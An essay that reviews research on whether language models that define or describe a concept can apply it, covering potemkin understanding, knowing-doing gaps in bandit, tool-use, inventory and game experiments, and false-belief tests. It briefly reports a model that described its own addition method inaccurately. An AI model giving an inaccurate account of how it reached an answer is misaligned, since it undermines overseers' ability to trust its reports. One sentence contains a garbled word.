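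A defender can reply that these simpler cues eventually stop being enough. The same words of praise can be sincere in one story and ironic in another, and the two stories are likely to continue differently. Once a model has learned the easy cues, its remaining errors are concentrated in cases like these, so further training pushes it towards the capacity, without guaranteeing that it gets there. Researchers have looked inside real models for evidence that they represent what a writer intends, and Andreas reviews some early examples.

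Even if the reply succeeds, it gives little support to the inference from description, because the argument about prediction applies equally to a model that nobody has asked to describe anything. The argument is a reason to have a higher estimate that the model has the capacity before hearing its description. If someone starts at 60% instead of 30%, a good description with the critic's likelihood ratio raises the estimate only to about 61%.

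For the description itself to be stronger evidence, a defender needs to show that learning to describe interpretation is connected to learning to interpret. The two may be connected because essays about fiction often quote a line and then explain it, and a model that had worked out what the line meant would be better at predicting the explanation. But Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added by carrying the 1, which did not match how it added, so we shouldn't assume such a connection. The connection might also appear mainly in weak models, which would do both badly. Once nearly every model explains interpretation well, a good explanation no longer helps identify the models that can interpret.

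### Too many questions to store

In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out that a machine could in principle pass Turing's test by looking up its replies in an enormous table of possible conversations. The philosopher Ned Block developed the idea in 1981. The neurobiologist Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, a preprint from 2026, replies that the table would have to be larger than the observable universe. Any real system that passes a demanding test must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

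Even one short story can have a huge number of versions. Suppose a longer version of the blanket story has twenty details that an examiner could change, such as the month, the narrator's job and what the landlord takes, with four options for each. That makes 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, different stories. A twenty-word answer is roughly 100 bytes, so storing one answer for each story would take about 110 terabytes. Gilestro conservatively puts the training text of Llama 3.1 70B, which anyone can download, at 4 to 15 terabytes, and the model at about 140 gigabytes. The answers would not fit in the training text, let alone in the model.

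A model needs far fewer stored answers for definitions than for cases. There may be ten thousand ways to ask what irony is, but one good paragraph answers them all, and a model can easily store it. By this argument, judgements about cases are much better evidence of the capacity than recited definitions are. An examiner can ask harder questions about the definition, such as whether a compliment can be ironic if the speaker means it, but these are questions about cases.

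Storing a definition is not the same as storing the judgments that follow from it. Turing thought it a fallacy to assume that a mind given a fact immediately sees all its consequences.

A critic can accept all this and point out that ruling out a table doesn't show that the model has the capacity. Most of the 1.1 trillion stories might have much the same answer, and a crude rule could produce it, such as saying that the author means the opposite whenever a narrator praises someone who takes things from the poor. A small program can give a huge number of different answers without storing them. Turing had written one for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and replied to any sixteen-figure number with another number, so it could take up to ten thousand trillion different questions. Gilestro also recognises limits to the argument from size. It rules out a table of everything,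 but models do memorise particular passages and test questions, and a file-compression program exploits patterns in text without understanding any of it.

The examiner can respond by choosing changes that would expose a crude rule. Suppose the landlord takes the blanket because it is crawling with lice and comes back that evening with two new ones. The rule still treats the narrator's praise as ironic, but a good reader wouldn't. Somebody could add an exception for lice, and the examiner could then change something else. A method that kept working on unfamiliar stories, however many changes the examiner made, would be a competence in Millière and Rathkopf's sense, even if no human reader used it. So the argument depends less on the number of possible questions than on how well the examiner chooses them.

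### The same standard for models and people

Some philosophers suspect that critics hold language models to a standard they would not apply to people. We accept that a friend can recognise irony without first testing her on altered stories.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, argue that if something converses coherently and knowledgeably, we should by default attribute mental states to it, and withdraw the attribution if we find good reason to. They mean this for undemanding states, such as beliefs and desires, and advise more caution about conscious experience. One reason for withdrawing an attribution could be uneven performance. They imagine a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests set by other instructors. The tutor would reasonably suspect that she had cheated or memorised the answers. Applied to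 a language model, the reasoning runs:

1. A model with a capacity should succeed reliably on every type of task for which that capacity is enough.
2. The model fails on one such task.
3. So the capacity is no longer the best explanation of its successes, and we should be less confident that the model has it.

Grzankowski and colleagues agree that this reasoning can be sound, but only if no other explanation of the failure is at least as good, and they point out that often one is. Language models were known for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". A model may receive that word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", and so have no direct access to the letters, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also make predictable mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two" without noticing that it should be Noah, but we don't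 conclude that they can't understand questions.

Anyone can invent an excuse for a failure, and with enough excuses, the claim that a model has a capacity would become impossible to disprove. A defender of the claim can avoid this by requiring each excuse to predict other results. If tokens cause the miscounting, the model should also miscount letters in other words, and should do better when someone types the word with a space between each letter. Likewise, a person who misses the mistake about Moses should correct herself when asked who built the ark. An excuse that explains only the failure it was invented for deserves little weight. Even a good excuse protects only an inference from performance in conversation, since it explains why a failure need not cancel the successes.

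Gilestro objects to a different kind of critic, one whose mind no evidence could change. In what he calls the mimicry trap, the critic starts out convinced that some being cannot have a certain ability. When the being does something that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else, the critic reclassifies that evidence as imitation.

Gilestro's main historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston. In 1772 printers there refused to publish her poems because they did not believe she had written them. Eighteen prominent Bostonians questioned her about the classics and then signed a statement that she was the author. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had "produced a Phillis Wheatley; but it could not produce a poet". It is hard to see what poem could have changed his mind. (Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the reasoning, and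 that the wrongs done to enslaved people have no equivalent in debates about language models.)

He proposes that critics name, before seeing the results, a test that would persuade them that a model's performance was no longer mimicry. It should be a test that someone could run, and passing it should also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. If the model passes, the critics should change their minds.

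The textbook critic can meet these conditions. A long run of correct verdicts on new stories would persuade her. She also applies her objection to people, and wouldn't credit a student who had memorised a study guide with interpreting stories. She would be in the mimicry trap only if a model passed her test and she then dismissed its verdicts as a better imitation. Gilestro makes a similar distinction about training data. He thinks researchers should check whether a model has already seen the test questions, but he objects to critics who use that possibility to dismiss every result without saying what check would satisfy them.

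The same standard can lead to different conclusions about a model and a person, as it did for the model and the unread speaker. Gilestro accepts that how a system was made is evidence about it. He imagines that the same language model had arrived on an alien probe, with its origin unknown, and suggests that many people would then think it more likely to be intelligent. If they were judging by its descriptions, they would have a good reason, because they would not know that it had learned from human textbooks.

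Gilestro replies that a system's origin should matter less as evidence accumulates from its behaviour and internal workings. That seems right when the evidence is the system's verdicts on new cases, but less so when it is repeated descriptions, which add little to the first one.

### A presumption against attribution

Some researchers think we should be reluctant to attribute mental abilities to machines because people do it too easily. They call this tendency the ELIZA effect, after a 1960s program that some users took for a therapist. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, turns their advice into the rule that behaviour is no evidence that an AI system has a cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to connect the two. One such reason would be that the system's symbols are grounded, meaning that its words are connected to the things they refer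 to. Rushing finds this rule in arguments by Emily Bender, Alexander Koller and Gary Marcus.

He then shows that the rule has an absurd consequence. Write H for "the system understands language", E for "it gives coherent answers" and A for "its symbols are grounded". He expresses the rule as four conditions:

- P(H | E) = P(H). Coherent answers alone leave the probability of understanding unchanged.
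- P(H | E, A) > P(H | A). If the symbols are grounded, coherent answers make understanding more likely.
- P(H | not E, not A) < P(H | not A). If the symbols are not grounded, incoherent answers make understanding less likely.
- P(H | E, A) > P(H | E). Among systems that give coherent answers, grounding makes understanding more likely.

Together these imply that P(A | not E) > P(A | E), meaning that a system that fails to answer coherently is more likely to have grounded symbols than one that succeeds. A made-up example shows why, with 100 systems that give coherent answers and 100 that don't.

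| | Coherent answers | No coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded systems that understand | 20 of 25 | 30 of 50 |
| Ungrounded systems that understand | 15 of 75 | 5 of 50 |
| All systems that understand | 35 of 100 | 35 of 100 |

Among grounded systems, 80% of those with coherent answers understand language, compared with 60% of the others. Among ungrounded systems, the figures are 20% and 10%. Since understanding is more common among coherent systems in both groups, the overall rates of understanding can be equal only if a smaller share of the coherent systems is grounded. Here, 25% of the coherent systems and 50% of the others are grounded, which makes both overall rates 35%. Rushing points out that, by this reasoning, a rubbish bin becomes more likely to have grounded symbols when it doesn't answer our questions.

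A defender of the rule might say that it was only meant as practical advice for people who attribute minds too readily. Rushing thinks a better remedy for that bias is to ask what could have caused the behaviour, how likely each explanation is, and how likely the ability is under each. Rushing also thinks surprising behaviour should make us reconsider the explanations.

He also considers a softer rule, under which behaviour is very weak evidence of an ability unless there is a theoretical reason to connect the two. He argues that this rule usually leads to the same absurdity unless the behaviour is very common. The textbook critic seems to hold something like this rule about descriptions, but she can accept that good descriptions are common, as in the earlier example, where 915 of 1,000 models gave one. She also supports giving them little weight with the kind of reason Rushing asks for,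 an account of what causes the behaviour.

Of these arguments, Rushing's comes closest to defending the inference from description. A description is a kind of behaviour, so if he is right, nobody can rule out descriptions as evidence in advance. But his argument doesn't settle how strong that evidence is, which depends on how often models that define a concept well can also apply it to new cases. If they often misapply it, the critic is right to give a good definition little weight.

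## Whether models that define a concept correctly can use it

Someone who can define a haiku can usually tell whether a poem is one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is also true of language models by asking them to define concepts and then giving them tasks that required those concepts. They called failures to use a correctly defined concept "potemkins", after Potemkin villages, which were façades made to look like real settlements.

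### Why short exams work on people

Someone who completely understood the concept of a haiku could tell whether any possible poem is one, and no exam can check that for every poem. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that short exams work because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will make that mistake in every haiku they write, so an examiner can find it with a question or two.

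They put the argument formally:

1. X is the set of all pieces of text that bear on the concept, including possible definitions and possible examples.
2. An interpretation is a function f that marks each piece of text in X as valid (1) or invalid (0). Only one interpretation, f*, is correct.
3. H is the set of interpretations that people can have. Every member of H except f* is a way for a person to misunderstand the concept.
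4. A keystone is a minimal set S of items from X such that, if an interpretation in H agrees with f* on every item in S, it must be f*.
5. M is the set of interpretations that language models can have. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with f* on a whole keystone but differs from f* somewhere else.

Suppose, for example, that people had only three ideas of a haiku: lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, lines of 5, 8 and 5, or any three-line poem. A poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 would then be a keystone, because only a person with the correct idea would reject it. A model that accepted any three-line poem with 17 syllables would also reject it, since it has 18. But that model would wrongly accept a poem with lines of 6, 6 and 5. No person in this example makes that mistake, so the question that works for people would not detect it.

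A keystone is a test that shows a person understands a concept if they pass it. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that a keystone is also a valid test of models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do, although it would be enough for models to have no misunderstandings that people lack. So if giving a good definition is a keystone for people, it shows that a model understands the concept only if models can't combine a correct definition with a misunderstanpeople don't have. Nobody can settle that by reasoning alone, so Mancoridis and colleagues ran an experiment.

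### Defining a concept and then applying it

The researchers chose 32 concepts from literary techniques (such as slant rhyme), game theory (such as Pareto optimality) and psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined all 32. The researchers marked the 224 definitions themselves and judged 94.2% of them correct. Their marking was fairly strict, and a definition of a Shakespearean sonnet, for instance, had to give both the rhyme scheme and the metre.

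After each correct definition, the model had to use the concept. In the classification task, it had to classify an example as an instance of the concept or not. In the generation task, it had to produce an instance that met certain constraints, such as a game in which a particular player has a strictly dominant strategy. In the editing task, it had to change an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance, such as by completing a haiku with a missing section.

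The researchers tried to use examples the models had not seen. They wrote literary examples themselves and took others from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. For the biases, behavioural scientists labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly. Because guessing would get half the classification questions right, the researchers doubled the error rate for that task, but not for the other two. On the doubled scale, 0 means perfect and 1 means no better than guessing, so the reported rate of 0.55 corresponds to wrong answers on about 27.5% of classification questions.

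| Task | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers | Lowest error rate | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | 27.5% | DeepSeek-R1, 23.5% | Qwen2-VL, 33% |
| Generation | 0.40 | 40% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 23% | Qwen2-VL, 62% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 29% | DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL, 52% |

The best-known example from Mancoridis and colleagues involves the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. GPT-4o explained the scheme clearly and correctly. When asked to write in it, the model produced words that did not rhyme, yet it correctly said they didn't rhyme when asked. The researchers say that no human would give this combination of answers.

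GPT-4o could tell afterwards that the words didn't rhyme, so its failure is hard to excuse on the grounds that it receives tokens rather than sounds. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that kind of excuse for miscounted letters in "strawberry". A better excuse might be that GPT-4o couldn't revise a word once it had written it. People also find it easier to spot a bad rhyme than to write a good one, although they usually notice a bad rhyme before they share the poem.

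Models that defined a concept correctly were right on more than 70% of classification questions, and 60% of the examples they generated were valid. They could therefore often use the concept, but having a capacity requires using it reliably. These results also don't show that the definition was evidence that the models could use the concept.

The 94.2% figure matters more for that question than the potemkin rates do. Take one of the 224 pairs of a model and a concept at random, and write D for "the model defines the concept correctly" and C for "the model can use it". By Bayes' theorem:

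P(C | D) = P(D | C) × P(C) / P(D) ≤ P(C) / 0.942

The inequality holds because P(D | C) can't be more than 1. So learning that the definition was correct can multiply the probability of C by at most 1.06. An estimate of 30% could rise to about 32%, and an estimate of 60% to about 64%. This limit applies even if every model that can use a concept defines it perfectly, and it doesn't depend on the doubling or on how difficult the tasks were.

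If the researchers had asked for something that only half the models got right, a good answer could have doubled the probability that a model can use the concept. Wrong definitions might also be informative, but the researchers tested use only after a correct definition, so we can't tell how informative. To calculate the likelihood ratio, they would also need to test how well models use the concepts they define badly.

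### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that fails to apply a concept could have a slightly wrong but stable idea of it, like the person with the eight-syllable line, or no stable idea at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to produce an example (or a non-example) of a concept, then showed it its own text in a separate conversation and asked whether it was an example. They doubled the rate of disagreement, as before, and called the result incoherence.

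GPT-4o scored 0.64, which means that it disagreed with itself in about 32% of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61. Two reasoning models, which developers train to write out their working at length before answering, scored much lower. o3-mini scored 0.03, or disagreement in about 1.5% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04.

These low scores are encouraging, but a model with a consistent misunderstanding could also get them. A model that always treated 5-8-5 as the syllable pattern of a haiku would write such poems, classify them as haikus and score 0, the best possible score. On the main tasks, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did no better overall than DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. R1 made fewer classification errors (23.5% against 28.5%) but more editing errors (52% against 36%).

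The researchers also built an automated procedure that needs no human markers:

1. Give the model a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions.
2. If it answers correctly, ask it to write five new questions that rely on the same concept.
3. Have it answer each new question, and also write a slightly incorrect answer.
4. Show the answers to the same model in a new prompt and ask whether each is correct.
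5. Count every case in which the grade differs from the expected one.

Averaged over nine models, the grade was unexpected about 31% of the time, which doubling turns into a score of 0.62. Mancoridis and colleagues describe this score as a lower bound on the potemkin rate. They argue that if a model marks its own answer as wrong, either the answer or the marking was wrong, and both are failures to understand the concept. The procedure misses cases in which the model gives a wrong answer and then approves it, so the true rate should be higher.

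The reported figure is a lower bound on how often the model makes at least one mistake in the two steps, not on how often it uses the concept wrongly. If a model answers 19% of questions wrongly and, independently, misgrades 19% of answers, it will disagree with itself about 31% of the time (2 × 0.19 × 0.81). Doubling that rate gives 0.62, so a model that is right 81% of the time at each step can produce the reported figure.

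The paper's own example shows a mistake in the grading step. Claude correctly answered that two people who share great-grandparents, but not grandparents, are second cousins. It then wrote a question about a man whose "dad's grandpa" was the brother of someone else's "mom's grandpa", and answered that the two would be third cousins. On review, it rejected this answer, although it was right. Two brothers' children are first cousins, their grandchildren second cousins, and their great-grandchildren third cousins.

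Some disagreements may also be unrelated to the concept. A model can write an ambiguous question with no single right answer, or accidentally write a correct answer while trying to write a slightly incorrect one. The initial correct answer is also weak evidence of understanding, because a model that guesses on a four-option question will be right a quarter of the time.

The two automated measures also rank the models differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the second-worst incoherence score but the best score on the longer procedure, at 0.36. o3-mini did well on incoherence, at 0.03, but poorly on the longer procedure, at 0.66. If both measured how well a model grasps concepts, they should agree more closely. The results with human labels are stronger evidence.

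### The missing human comparison

Mancoridis and colleagues claim that the failures are unlike human ones, but they did not give the tasks to people. They answered the worry that the tasks were too hard with examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make. These examples show that some of the failures look strange, but not how often people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet would fail to complete one, or how often people who can define strict dominance would fail to construct a game that has it. Writing verse to order is difficult, so a 40% error rate might be weaker evidence of misunderstanding than it seems.

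The framework needs this comparison because whether a definition is a keystone depends on how people perform. Students memorise definitions for exams and then can't use them, as Ryle's chess pupil couldn't use his maxims. If this is common, a correct definition is not a keystone even for people, and a model that fails in the same way has not shown an inhuman kind of misunderstanding. The researchers partly anticipated this by requiring models to get several classification questions right as well as the definition. They found only a modest improvement on ten further questions, but this again leaves open how people would do.

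This criticism weakens the claim that models are special, but it doesn't support inferring a capacity from a description. If people also define concepts they can't apply, then a good definition is weaker evidence of a capacity than we thought, for people as well as models.

The doubling matters less, but it makes the classification figure look worse to anyone who reads 0.55 as "wrong more than half the time", when the error rate is 27.5%. The 0.55 would be the share of questions on which the model guessed, if it either knows the answer or guesses, and its guesses are right half the time. That assumption is doubtful, since a model could be confidently wrong, and quoting the error rate is simpler.

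The age of the models is a bigger problem. All seven date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger models have replaced them. It isn't clear whether anyone has repeated the experiment on models from 2026. Until someone does, preferably with human participants too, the exact rates describe only how older models performed. The finding that models define concepts almost perfectly is more likely to still be true, because newer models are unlikely to have become worse at defining irony.

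### Working out the right choice and making another

Failures of use can be more serious than a failed rhyme. Researchers who study language models as agents, systems that take actions and respond to the results, have found that a model sometimes works out the right action and then takes a different one. They call this the knowing-doing gap. It can be measured as the difference between how often a model states the right action and how often it takes it.

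*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a classic problem, the multi-armed bandit. The model chooses among several buttons. Each button gives a random reward, some give more on average than others, and the aim is to collect as much as possible in 50 presses. A player who always presses the best button found so far may never discover a better one.

The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule is a standard solution. In a common version, the player works out a value for each button a:

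value(a) = average reward from a + √(2 ln t / n(a))

Here t is the number of presses so far and n(a) is the number of those on button a. The second term is a bonus for buttons the player has rarely tried, and an untried button counts as having infinite value. The player then presses the button with the highest value.

Schmied and colleagues print a sample prompt with five buttons. After five presses, red has given a reward of 0.5, blue 0.1 and orange −0.5, and green has given rewards of 0.3 and 0.24. Nobody has pressed yellow. The greedy choice is red, which has the highest value among the buttons tried, while the UCB choice is yellow.

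The researchers asked Gemma2 27B, a medium-sized model from Google, to write out the UCB rule, compute the values and then act on them. They counted its working as correct if it gave the highest value to the right button. In the April 2025 version of the paper, the working was correct 87% of the time. Yet when it was correct, the model made the greedy choice 58% of the time and the best choice only 21% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 64% for the greedy share.) Even if the model had always made the best choice when its working was wrong, its rate of best choices would be more than 50 percentage points below its rate of correct working.

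In this experiment, writing out the UCB rule is a general description, computing the values for these buttons is a case judgement, and pressing a button is use. The potemkin experiments found models that described a concept correctly but misjudged cases of it. Here the model usually got the judgement right as well, but still failed at use. Correct verdicts on new cases therefore show that a model can reach the verdict, but don't guarantee that the verdict will affect what it does next.

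The failure could be reduced, however. When the researchers made the model try every button before choosing freely, Gemma2 27B came close to matching the UCB rule. It could evidently choose well once it had some information about each option, and its main weakness was exploring too little. Further training that rewarded good outcomes also helped the smaller versions. Gemma2 2B explored more and earned more, and in noughts and crosses its average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 would mean winning every game. This training was a little like the echolocation course, where beginners who already knew what to do improved over weeks of trials with feedback.

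### Does more reasoning close the gap?

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, measured the gap for a different decision, whether to use an external tool. A model needs a weather service to report today's weather in Paris but should not need one to name the capital of France. They gave 18 models 1,076 tasks in two ways. In one, the model only had to say which tools the task required. In the other, it did the task and could use any tools. The gap is the share of tasks on which the model judged correctly but acted wrongly, minus the share on which it judged wrongly but acted correctly.

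On tasks that needed external tools throughout, the gap was 42.6 points for the standard version of Qwen3-235B and 2.0 for the reasoning version. The results are very different on mixed tasks, where some steps need a tool and others don't, so the smaller gap isn't a simple success for reasoning.

| Model and type of task | Both right | Judgement right, action wrong | Judgement wrong, action right | Both wrong |
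|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B standard, tool tasks | 53% | 44% | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen3-235B reasoning, tool tasks | 92% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-4o, mixed tasks | 1% | 5% | 5% | 89% |
| GPT-5, mixed tasks | 8% | 74% | 1% | 17% |

On the mixed tasks, GPT-5 had a gap of 72.6 points and the later GPT-5.5 had a gap of 56.0. GPT-4o had no gap, but only because it was nearly always wrong about which tools it needed, so it had few correct judgements to act on. The gap can therefore grow as models improve, if their judgements improve faster than their actions, and a small gap is a good sign only when the judgements are correct.

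People could also disagree about what counts as an error. On tasks that needed no tool, the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 often judged correctly that it could manage without one and then used one anyway. Li and colleagues count this as an error because it wastes time and money, but a cautious person might also look up something they were fairly sure of. Failing to use a tool that the task requires is more clearly an error, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B improved most in this respect.

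### Running a warehouse

In the experiments so far, the right answer was known for each decision. Over a longer task, a model can do badly because it misread the situation, or because it read the situation correctly but responded badly. The final score doesn't distinguish the two, so Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, designed a simulation that separates them.

The model manages stock for an electronics importer over 26 weeks. Six hidden problems can occur, including port congestion, a failing supplier and a canal closure. Each week the model sees noisy signs of these problems, such as longer waits for ships to dock. It then places an order and writes down its reasons, so the researchers can check whether it identified the problem.

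They compared its costs with those of two simple programs. One ignores all signs of trouble and orders up to a fixed level. The other updates the probability of each hidden problem by Bayes' theorem, using the same weekly information as the model, and picks the order that it expects to be cheapest. The skill score is:

skill = (cost of ignoring the signs − model's cost) / (cost of ignoring the signs − cost of the Bayesian program)

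In one episode, ignoring the signs cost $9,101, while the Bayesian program spent $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. Compared with ignoring the signs, Claude saved $562 and the program saved $2,169, so Claude's skill was 562 / 2,169, or 0.26.

Deb and Krishnan ran four 2026 models on 50 episodes each. Each model identified 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week, but their skill scores differed widely: 0.62 for GPT-5.4, 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 5, −0.13 for Grok 4.5 and −0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The two models with negative scores noticed problems slightly faster than the other two, but would have saved money by ignoring the problems.

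In one episode, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly reported that the port was congested, but it treated 104 units stuck there as if they would soon arrive and ordered nothing while its shelves were empty. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly identified a two-week canal closure, but then spent heavily on air freight, fixed shipping rates and extra stock, most of which it didn't need.

This is only partly a gap between knowing and doing. Gemma2 27B had computed which button to press, but the models in the warehouse had worked out what was wrong, which is different from working out how much to order. Claude's mistake about the 104 units was a mistake in reasoning, and a manager who made it would not know the right course of action. The Bayesian program also had an advantage, as the researchers acknowledge, because it had the exact probability that congestion would last another week, whereas the models had only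 a description in words. Still, the experiment clearly shows that correct diagnosis isn't enough. Each score comes from a single run per episode, but the differences between models are large.

The researchers also report that, in episodes with long disruptions, models ran out of stock in between 34% and 43% of the weeks when they had identified a real problem. The rate was lower in weeks when they had missed the problem, because serious problems are easier to notice and more likely to cause a shortage. The figure is therefore weaker evidence against the models than it seems.

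### Playing against a predictable opponent

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for the gap in games with hidden information. In the simplest game, the model and an opponent each choose action A or B in every round, and a table in the prompt gives the payoffs. The opponent picks A with a fixed probability. A player can estimate that probability from past rounds and use it to calculate which action has the higher average payoff.

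The researchers used probes to read an estimate of the opponent's strategy from the internal states of three models. The models would have scored higher in about 95% of games by choosing the best reply to that estimate. Llama 3.1 70B got only about a third of the way from random play to the best possible play. It is debatable whether an internal state that a model doesn't use should count as knowledge, but the models would also have scored higher by acting on the estimates they gave when asked.

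Part of the reason was the models' bias toward the letter A. When A was the best reply, they often gave it a probability above 0.9, but they were much less likely to choose B when B was best. Sobotka and colleagues swapped the labels and found that the bias followed the letter rather than the option's position in the list. They also put the probe's findings in the prompt, which changed how the models played but did not consistently raise their payoffs.

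The prompt told the models to reply with only the letter of an action, so they could not write out the calculation. A person who had to answer instantly might also do worse than their beliefs would allow. This is a limit on performance, and the models might have shown more competence if they could have written it out. For GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, the gap largely disappeared with two actions but returned with three.

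These results make it hard to treat success on one task as evidence of every related ability. A model can define the rule, apply it to the case and still choose by the letter. SimpleToM tests for a similar gap in theory of mind, with questions about what a character knows and what she will do.

### Does running its own code count?

Gemma2 27B could write out the UCB rule, and a short program could apply it. If the developers let the model write that program and connect its output to the buttons, the system would press the right button nearly every time. It would still be unclear whether the model had acquired the capacity to choose well or whether the program was making the choices instead.

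Van Duijn and colleagues suggest first deciding whether a claim is about the model or the agent. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that constructs the model's prompts, runs its tools and returns the results. The agent may have a capacity that the model alone lacks. They cite the card game Hanabi, where models coordinated badly until the harness added steps for reasoning and checking. They also compare the harness to a notebook, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued can be part of a person's thinking if that person reliably consults it.

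On this approach, the model and code together have the capacity to choose buttons, in the practical sense that they reliably succeed. The model alone has a different capacity, to write a program that chooses them. We talk about people in much the same way. We say that someone who needs paper for long division can do long division, and we mention the paper only if she might have to manage without it.

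But the code must work in general, so a program that just prints 95 when someone asks for 36 plus 59 doesn't count. The system must also use the code when it is needed, without being told to. If a user has to recognise that the problem calls for a program, part of the capacity belongs to the user. On the mixed tasks in the study by Li and colleagues, even GPT-5 usually failed to match its tools to the task, which suggests that this second condition is not easy to meet.

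This case is a problem for the textbook knowledge objection. A program is a general description that is precise enough for a computer to follow. If a model has learned the UCB rule only from textbooks and has never played a bandit game, its description and a computer are still enough to play well. So for any capacity that someone can describe completely, a good enough description gets a system most of the way to having it. Echolocation is different, because even a precise description of it would not train the biologist's ears.

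A program can check for some of the concepts in the potemkin experiment. It can identify strict dominance by comparing payoffs, and most rhymes by using a pronouncing dictionary. It is harder to see how one could find the sunk cost fallacy in a Reddit post without asking a language model to read it.

Identifying authorial intention raises the same problem as the Reddit post. A program for interpreting the blanket story could list the characters and put the events in order. But it would need a language model to check whether "the most generous man in the county" fits what the landlord does, and the model would have to detect the mismatch without the program's help.

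## Whether models that identify a belief can predict what follows from it

Suppose a model reads a new story and correctly answers that a character doesn't know something. This case judgement is harder for a sceptic to explain away than a definition of theory of mind, but she can still ask what the model can do with it. People work out each other's beliefs largely to predict what others will do, or to decide whether to blame them for what they did. Someone who could always tell you what another person believed, but never used it to predict anything, would lack much of the capacity.

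Psychologists use the term "explicit theory of mind" for the ability to say what someone believes when asked. Applied theory of mind is the ability to use that belief to predict or judge what the person does. Some people, too, identify others' beliefs correctly but have trouble using them to predict behaviour.

### False-belief tests on 41 models

The usual test of theory of mind is a false-belief story like the one about Maxi and his chocolate. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 12 stories of this kind with 16 versions each. In a typical story, John puts a book in a box and someone else moves it to a basket. John sees the move in half of the versions and is away in the other half. The text ends with either "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the".

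The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the two possible endings:

log odds = log P(box) − log P(basket)

A positive value means that the model favours the box, which is right if John was away, and a negative value means that it favours the basket, which is right if he saw the move. In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds differed reliably between the two situations, always in the right direction. This is a weak test, because a model could pass it by favouring the box every time, but less strongly when John saw the move. Counting only which ending a model favoured, the average accuracy was 56.4% and the best was 74.5%, while guessing would score 50%. People who completed the same sentences were right 82.7% of the time. Larger models did better, gaining about 8 points for each tenfold increase in parameters.

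People and most models also favored the box more when the last sentence used "John thinks" than when it used "John looks for". Trott and colleagues suggest that "thinks" often comes before claims that are doubtful or false, a pattern a model could learn from text. The wording affected people's answers about as much as a typical model's, but what John had seen affected people's answers much more than any model's. So when a model correctly attributes a false belief, the word "thinks" may be part of the reason.

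The 41 models were fairly small, and Trott and colleagues left out the leading commercial ones because their makers disclose too little about training. Leading models are much better at identifying what a character knows, but it is less clear whether they can use that knowledge.

### The mouldy Pringles

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested this with 1,147 stories of two sentences each. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story comes with three questions, making 3,441 in all:

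1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
3. Mary pays for the chips. Is that reasonable? (Yes.)

The first question tests explicit theory of mind, and the other two test applied theory of mind. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "notices", so a reader has to infer that nobody can see through a Pringles can. Other stories involve second-hand goods with hidden faults, locked phones, or a pupil who cheats on a different floor of the school. Language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories, and the researchers kept only those that three human annotators all approved.

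They tested 21 models. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

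Guessing would score 50% on each question. GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B all scored above 95% on awareness and at least 30 points lower on behaviour. GPT-5 scored 98.5% on awareness and 64.4% on behaviour, so in at least 34% of the stories it correctly answered that the character was unaware but wrongly predicted what that character would do.

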